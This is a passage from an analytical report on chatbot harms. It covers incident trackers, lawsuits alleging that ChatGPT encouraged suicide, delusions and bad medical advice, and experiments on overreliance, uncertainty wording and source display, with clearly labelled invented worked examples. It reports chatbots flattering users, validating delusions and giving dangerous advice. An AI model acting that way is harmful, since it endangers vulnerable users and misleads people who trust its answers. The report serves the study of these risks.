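The number of errors in formal records nearly doubled, but that is weak evidence of how often they happened. Atherton warns against using the groups to measure frequency, since they partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, after noticing reports of fake videos in Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases. As a result, the May to July batch includes more incidents from Kosovo than incidents of chatbots contributing to self-harm, violence or delusion anywhere in the world. Many of the added incidents are also old. At least eight of the 11 chatbot incidents added in those months happened before 2026.

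The individual entries are more useful than the counts because they show the different ways harm can occur. In one, a person customised ChatGPT as a "boyfriend", spent more than 20 hours a week with it and described intense grief when it lost the memory of their conversations, a harm that did not require a false answer. In another, police in the English West Midlands reportedly used erroneous information from Copilot when deciding whether to ban away supporters from a football match. This involved both a false answer and officers who relied on it, and it affected fans who had never asked Copilot anything. Atherton filed this entry under failures by public institutions, rather than with the errors in formal records or the chatbot harms.

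The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws automatically on news articles. It lists about 17,600 incidents and hazards, meaning events that have led to harm or might do so, around 11 times as many as the MIT tracker. In the monitor's data, incidents get more coverage than before but make up a smaller share of AI news. Because press coverage of AI has grown so much, a rising count of reported incidents is weak evidence of rising harm.

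The databases also do not measure severity reliably. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports of ten incidents and rated each for ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers conventionally call this "fair". Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final joint ratings at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, which is a low standard.

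The test covered only ten incidents, and the reports were often incomplete, so raters might agree more in a larger test. But if two trained people reading the same reports differ this much about how serious the harm was, small differences in the tracker's severity ratings can't show that one kind of harm is worse than another.

### Lawsuits over suicide and delusion

The most serious allegations against chatbots appear in lawsuits, most of them against OpenAI. A Lebanese father has joined 33 coordinated cases in California, alleging that conversations with ChatGPT led to his 15-year-old son's suicide, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In another suit, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled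 Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Both accounts are plaintiffs' allegations, and a complaint does not establish that the events happened as described or that the chatbot caused them.

A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, which led him to put off seeking care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). If his account is right, the false advice, his trust in it and his decision to wait were all necessary for the injury. The spiritual guidance may have increased his trust without making the medical advice any more accurate.

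In October 2026, eight US states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares the eight states' suits, which allege all three harms. The states accuse ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, and of encouraging delusions. They also argue that its flattery and imitation of emotion build dependence, and that it damages critical thinking. Their main charge, that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, is an accusation of winning unearned trust, as is their objection to the company's description of ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable".

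The states' choice doesn't mean that unearned trust does the most damage. Lawyers build cases around what they can prove, and it is probably easier to show that a company's advertising was misleading than that a particular conversation caused a death.

Causation is hard to establish in the individual cases too. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a related suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In the suicide cases, the person may have been ill or in despair before the conversations began. If about 1 in 300 conversations involves a severely vulnerable user, a very large chatbot service has hundreds of thousands of such users every day, and some of them will die soon afterwards regardless of how the chatbot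 responds.

This is a reason to examine each case closely rather than dismiss them all. A service that talks to so many people in crisis has many chances to make things worse, and the Claude study includes conversations in which a chatbot validated delusions at length. Lawsuits can also produce evidence that the other records lack, since a court may obtain a person's full chat history, medical records and testimony from relatives. That evidence could eventually support firmer conclusions about a few people than the analysis of 1.5 million conversations can about anyone.

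### Harms that leave no record

Suppose the parent gives the child twice the safe dose of paracetamol. The chat logs would contain a short question, a fluent answer and perhaps a thank-you. A model rating the conversation might flag the error if it had the correct dose for comparison, but it would find no sign of harm unless the parent came back to describe it. If the child recovers after a bad night, the parent may blame the fever. If the child goes to hospital, the doctors will record an overdose but may never ask where the parent got the dose. A newspaper would hear of it only if the child came to very serious harm and somebody mentioned the chatbot.

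Errors that nobody discovers are likely to be the most under-recorded form of misinformation. Court filings with invented citations are unusually visible because an opponent has a reason to check them and a judge records the result. Most people who act on a false answer about a benefit, a tax rule or a medicine have no opponent to check it, and they lose money or time without finding out why.

Loss of skill is even harder to detect in these records. Sharma and colleagues examined one conversation at a time, so they could not see whether someone who asked for help with an email in January had stopped writing their own by June. They also exclude most loss of skill from their definition, because they reason that someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to navigate by the stars is no less in charge of their life. A doctor's ability to notice growths can decline without any single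 incident to report. Simon Mylius, who works on the MIT tracker, told Booth that some harms are hard to see in any one incident but "add up to quite significant harms overall".

Conversations with a chatbot can harm people other than the user, but ratings and transcripts reflect only the user's side. When Claude tells someone that their partner is a narcissist, the partner isn't there to object, and the user may give the conversation a thumbs up. If a user sends someone a message that a chatbot wrote, the recipient may not know that a chatbot wrote it.

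Underreliance is almost invisible in these records. If someone ignored a chatbot's correct advice to go to hospital and died of a heart attack, a news report would describe the death but not the ignored advice. The incident databases also omit benefits, such as a parent going to hospital because a chatbot recommended it. They don't record how many people used the same chatbot safely either, so nobody can use them to calculate how risky a chatbot is or whether its users would have been safer without it.

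These gaps affect the three harms unequally. Transcripts over-represent problems that users put into words, such as delusions and declared dependence, while news reports and lawsuits focus on deaths and public embarrassment. Ordinary false answers and the slow loss of skills are least likely to appear in either, so the rise in delusion cases can't show that those harms have become less important.

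Finding them would require following people as well as conversations. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews with users, analysis of many conversations by the same person, and randomised trials. For a harm like the overdose, poison centres and emergency departments could take the simpler step of asking where the patient or parent got the dosing information, which might find cases that none of these records contain.

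## Which change would prevent the most harm

Nobody has a full count of the harm chatbots do, but we can estimate how much a particular change would reduce it. Harm from a false answer usually follows the same steps: someone asks a question, the chatbot gets it wrong, the person accepts the answer, and acting on it hurts someone.

### A formula for expected harm

Multiplying those steps together and adding the harm that needs no error gives:

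expected harm = *N* × *e* × *a* × *c* + *D*

- *N* is the number of answers people receive.
- *e* is the error rate, the share of those answers that are wrong.
- *a* is the acceptance rate for wrong answers.
- *c* is the average cost of an accepted error, compared with what would have happened without the chatbot.
- *D* is the harm that needs no error, such as a doctor's loss of skill or a user's grief when a companion app closes.

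More misinformation means a higher *e*. Overreliance in the narrow sense means a higher *a*, and in the wider sense it adds to *D*. Unearned trust has no term of its own, but it does harm by raising *a*, by leading people to ask more questions or more serious ones, or by making them dependent. A company that lowered its users' trust would therefore prevent harm only if it changed at least one of these terms.

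In *Beyond Truth Discovery*, a study of rumours, Yao, Dasari and colleagues (2026) similarly rate false claims about disasters by how believable they are and how much harm they would do if people believed them. The claim that hurricanes get their names at random is fairly harmless, but the claim that a $750 federal relief payment is a loan could stop survivors from applying for it.

Yao and colleagues rate each claim separately, which avoids a weakness of the formula. Suppose 10 of 100 errors would cost $1,000 each and the rest nothing, so the average cost is $100. If people accept 80 of the errors, the formula puts the harm at $8,000. But if only two of those 80 are expensive errors, because people are more careful about serious matters, the real harm is $2,000. The averages work only when people are about as likely to accept expensive errors as cheap ones.

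### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Users accept 80% of the wrong answers and 90% of the correct ones.

| Change | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 810 |
| The chatbot makes half as many errors | 40 | 855 |
| It makes half as many errors, but users relax and accept 95% of them | about 48 | at least 855 |
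| Users accept half as many wrong answers | 40 | 810 |
| Users accept half as many answers of every kind | 40 | 405 |

Halving the number of errors and halving the rate at which users accept wrong answers each leave 40 accepted errors. But halving the number of errors also makes 50 wrong answers correct, and users accept 45 of those.

The last row shows what might happen if a campaign simply made people distrust chatbots. Users would accept 40 fewer wrong answers but reject 405 more correct ones, about ten for each error prevented. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

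### Why shares of blame do not add up

The 80 accepted errors cannot be divided into a share due to misinformation and a share due to overreliance, because all 80 would disappear if either the chatbot made no errors or users accepted no wrong answers. Each cause is therefore responsible for 100% of the harm, and the two shares add up to 200%.

Smaller changes have the same problem. Halving the errors or halving how often people accept wrong answers would each prevent 40 of the 80, but doing both would prevent only 60, so whichever change comes second seems half as effective as the first. Averaging the two orders would not help anyone decide what to do, because eliminating either cause would get half the credit whether the chatbot was wrong 1% of the time or 50%.

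The gain from a particular change does not have this problem, as long as everything else stays as it is now. Comparing gains may favour work on errors in one field and on acceptance in another.

### Law, medicine, news and personal advice

The terms are multiplied, so halving any one of them halves the harm from errors in every field. The fields differ in how easy each term is to change and in what people lose by rejecting good advice. The figures below are also invented, though they roughly follow the evidence on how easily people can check answers in each field. Each row covers 1,000 answers and assumes users accept 90% of the correct ones.

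| Field | Wrong answers | Share of them accepted | Cost of accepting a wrong answer | Cost of rejecting a correct one | Harm from accepted errors | Net effect of halving all acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 100 | 30% | $5,000 | $5 | $150,000 | saves about $73,000 |
| Medicine | 50 | 60% | $1,000 | $200 | $30,000 | loses about $71,000 |
| News | 200 | 80% | $1 | $0.50 | $160 | loses $100 |
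| Personal advice | 100 | 90% | $300 | $50 | $27,000 | loses about $7,000 |

General suspicion makes sense for legal citations. A lawyer who doubts a genuine citation looks it up and then uses it anyway, so the doubt does almost no harm. Software could also look up every citation before a brief is filed, without relying on the lawyer's judgement.

It makes less sense in medicine, where rejecting good advice does much more harm. A better approach is to target particular errors, for example by showing the official leaflet beside any dose the chatbot gives. There is no such leaflet for someone describing symptoms, so the chatbot may help more by asking the questions a doctor would ask.

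A typical news error does little damage. With these numbers, about 940,000 news answers would do as much harm as 1,000 legal ones, but people may well ask for that many. Few readers will check an answer about a trade dispute, so the improvement has to come mainly from developers, who could start by correcting outdated facts.

Personal advice fits the formula worst. Nobody can look up whether a husband is a narcissist, and the $27,000 figure leaves out dependence and any harm to the husband. Asking users to check sources would prevent little harm here, and making the model agree with them less readily would probably prevent more.

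### Whether people check less as systems improve

The gain from better models would be smaller than it looks if people responded by checking less. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on automatic equipment in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency, or checking a system too little, occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites several studies in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment it describes, people noticed more failures when a system was less reliable, but even then they noticed fewer than people who did the task by hand.

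Checking an AI's answers less often can be reasonable when errors are rare. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people look at information more often when it is more valuable and easier to get. Someone who finds an error in one of every ten answers gains more from checking than someone who finds one in a hundred.

The effect doesn't appear in every experiment. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested whether people's minds wander more when they supervise a more reliable system, and found no difference. But it had only 16 participants, and a wandering mind is only one reason people fail to check.

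Face-matching studies provide more support. In one that Kokje and colleagues review, people adjusted their reliance on the software to match its real accuracy, even though nobody had told them how accurate it was. In another, participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, and they relied on the software more after it repeatedly gave good advice.

The evidence on chatbots is less direct. Kim and colleagues asked people difficult medical questions and let them use any source they liked (*I'm Not Sure, But…*, 2024). Participants without a chatbot based their answers on their own web search 92.9% of the time, compared with 19.1% for those who saw a chatbot's answer. So having an answer greatly reduces searching, but the experiment did not vary the chatbot's accuracy.

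In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 368,644 cases in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, from chats that people had shared publicly or agreed to donate. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these cases, but the rate varied widely between conversations. In the tenth of longer conversations where users questioned answers most often, they questioned at least 70% of them.

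The true amount of checking could be higher or lower. Biswas and Lin couldn't see users who opened an official website in another tab, and they excluded answers that got no reply. They also don't know whether the questioned answers were wrong.

Surveys give different estimates of how many people check AI output. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they checked it at least some of the time. But *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than one in three users verified AI content. The wording may explain much of the difference, since "at least some of the time" includes a person who checks one answer a month.

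All of this evidence is about people at one point in time. To show that users become less careful as chatbots improve, a study would have to follow the same people while their chatbot became more accurate.

But users who already accept 80% of wrong answers can't relax their checking much further, so any cut in errors of more than 20% will still reduce the number they accept. A careful law firm could relax more. Suppose it accepts 10 of 100 wrong citations. If a better model makes only 50 errors but the firm starts accepting 30% of them, it will accept 15.

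The same arithmetic counts against the argument that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time. In 1,000 answers, the better model gives 10 wrong ones, so users can accept at most 10. The worse model gives 500, and users would have to reject at least 98% of them to do as well. In the experiments on cognitive surrender, people rejected only about 20% of the wrong answers from a chatbot that was right about half the time, and at that rate they would accept 400 of the 500. The better model could still do more harm, but only if people asked it more than 40 times as many questions, or questions on which each error did more than 40 times as much harm.

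### Telling users when the chatbot is unsure

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people accept fewer errors when a chatbot expresses uncertainty. Each of their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no questions. The chatbot's answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023, and half were wrong. For some participants, a random half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" or "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

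| What participants saw | Correct when the chatbot was right | Correct when the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Chatbot without expressions of uncertainty | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| "There is uncertainty, but…" | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" | 90.2% | 47.8% |

The questions had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered incorrectly when the chatbot was wrong had agreed with it. By that measure, the phrase "I'm not sure" lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 67.0% to 52.2% without lowering acceptance of correct ones. This reversed nearly half of the drop in accuracy that the chatbot's errors had caused compared with having no chatbot.

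The wording also changes how often a chatbot must be right to help at all. At the rates in the table, people do better with the plain chatbot than without one only if it is right at least 75% of the time. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a similar threshold from automation research, in which aids that were right less than about 70% to 75% of the time could leave people worse off. With "I'm not sure", the threshold falls to about 58%. It was lower still in the first experiment on cognitive surrender, probably because participants there had only their own reasoning to fall back on, while Kim's participants could search the web.

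Expressing uncertainty can also make people less accurate when the chatbot is right. Adding "There is uncertainty" to correct answers reduced participants' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%, while adding it to wrong answers raised their accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. If a chatbot that was right 90% of the time added the phrase to all of 1,000 answers, people would avoid about 15 errors but make about 105 new ones. "I'm not sure" had a better ratio, with about 8 errors avoided and 33 added. Either phrase does much more good if the chatbot uses it mainly when it is likely to be wrong, which Kim's chatbot did not do. The analysis of right and wrong answers was exploratory, so these figures are rough.

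Participants who saw "I'm not sure" were also less willing to use the system (2.91 versus 3.25 on a five-point scale), which may make companies reluctant to adopt the wording.

The exact wording of an AI's answer strongly affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on one that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% on one that began "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

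A later trial was less encouraging. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions, again with half of the AI's answers wrong. Some saw no measure of uncertainty. Others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the most uncertain words. None of the three displays made participants more accurate. Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. With the diagram, people clicked a link on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%.

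People who saw the diagram may have relied on the scores instead of checking the answers. That would be reasonable if the scores were accurate, but language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers. The displays also had less overreliance to correct, because participants who didn't see them got about half of the questions right when the AI was wrong, compared with a third in Kim's experiment. And a phrase at the start of an answer is harder to overlook or misread than a diagram.

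In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, expressions of uncertainty were only weakly associated with what users did next. When an answer contained one, the odds that the user asked for support rather than accepting the answer were about 10% higher, and the odds that the user disputed it were about 4% higher. Some chatbots may express uncertainty too often for it to help, since users can't treat most answers as doubtful. Grok expressed uncertainty in 62% of its answers.

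### Making users think first

Another approach is to make people form their own view before they see an AI's advice. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a Harvard experiment that tried this with a simulated AI. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's advice and explanation immediately, while others had to ask for the advice, wait for it or choose an ingredient first.

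When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its advice right away made the same mistake 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who had to think first. Across all the meals, though, the two groups identified the right ingredient about equally often. The group that thought first must have done slightly worse when the AI was right, which offset some of its gain.

Participants disliked having to think first, and those who already tended to reason carefully seem to have benefited most. A researcher interviewed by Communications of the ACM expected that doctors and lawyers would tolerate such interruptions but that consumers would abandon a product that used them. The prompts would not protect consumers who switched to a chatbot without them.

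Kokje and colleagues tested a less intrusive version with 86 people matching faces. Participants decided first and saw the software's prediction only if it disagreed with them. Compared with showing every prediction from the start, this reduced rejections of correct advice from 5.6% to 4.0% of all decisions, and acceptances of wrong advice from 2.1% to 0.9%. But in another 1.9% of decisions, participants made the same mistake as the software, so they never saw its prediction. Including these, they agreed with wrong predictions in 2.8% of decisions, compared with 2.1% when they saw every prediction, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

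Both experiments used tasks that people can attempt alone. A parent who doesn't know how much paracetamol to give has no first answer to compare with the chatbot's, and a guess wouldn't help them spot a wrong dose. Forming an answer before seeing the chatbot's is more useful for a doctor reading a scan or a manager judging a job application.

It may also be possible to interrupt people only when they need it. Liu and colleagues suggest detecting overreliance as it happens from behaviour such as copying whole sections of text. This would spare careful users unnecessary interruptions, but no one has tested how much harm it would prevent.

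### Showing the source

Sources have an advantage over general warnings, because a good source should help people reject wrong answers and accept correct ones. But a source only helps if users have it and read it. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, while 1.3% included a written web address. Their software sometimes detected appeals to authority where there were none, and the records may have lost some links. The real gap is therefore probably smaller, but an answer can still often sound well sourced without giving the user anything to open.

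Links help only a little when people don't follow them. In Kim's experiment, participants clicked a link on about a third of the questions but reported relying on the linked sources for about two thirds. One explained that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, they assumed the answer was right, so the link seems to have reassured them without leading them to check the source.

Placing the relevant text next to an AI's answer removes most of the effort of checking it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three ways of helping people judge an AI's answer about a document. Some people had only the document, others saw passages the system had retrieved from it, and others saw an explanation written by a language model. The passages and the explanation both made checking faster without reducing accuracy. But the passages made people rely on the AI less, while the explanation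 made them rely on it and trust it more.

Accuracy was slightly lower with the passages than with the whole document when an answer combined information from several places, as a list or summary does. The passages are therefore best suited to questions with a short answer in one place, such as a dose or a deadline.

*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that some explanations help because people decide strategically whether to engage with them, and it reports situations in which explanations reduced overreliance. If people do decide this way, users who skip a long explanation may still read one sentence from a leaflet, because reading it takes less effort than it saves.

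Sending people to search online is riskier than having the chatbot show them an official source. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which searching online to evaluate false news stories made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true. A parent who searches for a wrong dose may find a forum post that repeats it. A chatbot can avoid this by displaying the official leaflet.

### Warnings and training

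The easiest measure is a general warning that AI can make mistakes, but most people already know this. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents disliked general warnings and preferred specific guidance to check results or give feedback. In the experiment on chatty health assistants, a button that showed whether evidence supported an answer reduced people's trust in false answers, but a warning icon did not.

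Specific prompts may do slightly better. Biswas and Lin found that when a chatbot suggested checking an answer, the odds that the user asked for support or disputed it were about 23% higher than when it didn't. But chatbots probably make such suggestions when an answer is doubtful, so the user may have been reacting to the answer rather than the suggestion.

Simple practice or training can't eliminate complacency, which affects beginners and experts alike, according to Parasuraman and Manzey. Much of their evidence concerns people who monitor equipment while doing other work. Someone who asks a chatbot one question has more attention to spare, so training might help them more.

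Yazan and colleagues found that people who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. But they did not assign anyone to learn about chatbots, and the people who knew more may have been better informed or more careful in general. There seem to be no trials that train some chatbot users, leave others untrained and then count the wrong answers each group accepts. Such trials would also need to count the correct answers each group rejects, because a course full of examples of AI errors could easily make people reject more correct answers as well as more wrong ones.

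### Comparing the gains

In the invented example, users accept 80 wrong answers in 1,000 without any change. The phrase "I'm not sure" reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 22%, which would leave about 62. Thinking first reduced it by 25%, which would leave 60. Payment combined with immediate feedback did about as well in the experiments on cognitive surrender, but nobody can pay people for each correct answer in daily life.

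Better models have achieved larger reductions. OpenAI reports that the share of ChatGPT answers with a major error was 77% lower with the reasoning version of GPT-5 than with GPT-4o. The same drop in the example would replace 77 wrong answers with correct ones and leave 23 wrong. Users would accept about 19 of those 23 at the old rate, or all 23 if they stopped checking.

The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different tasks and older models. It also favours accuracy because it leaves out cost, and building a new model costs far more than changing a phrase. But the advantage of improving accuracy is large, and for questions with a correct answer, reducing errors is the only one of these changes that doesn't depend on users behaving differently.

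A developer can combine the measures, although each then prevents less. Saying "I'm not sure" would prevent about 18 accepted errors with the old model but only about 4 with the new one. As errors become rarer, the phrase becomes harder to justify on ordinary questions, because it still leads users to reject some good advice. It remains worthwhile where a single error can kill, but showing the leaflet is better because it leads users to reject almost no good advice.

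None of these figures includes *D*, which a more accurate chatbot may increase. The trials of uncertainty wording, think-first prompts and source passages did not measure what users could do alone months later. The best evidence on reducing *D* is the school experiment in Turkey, where giving hints instead of answers avoided the drop in exam scores. A company that judged its chatbot only by accuracy would have no reason to offer hints.
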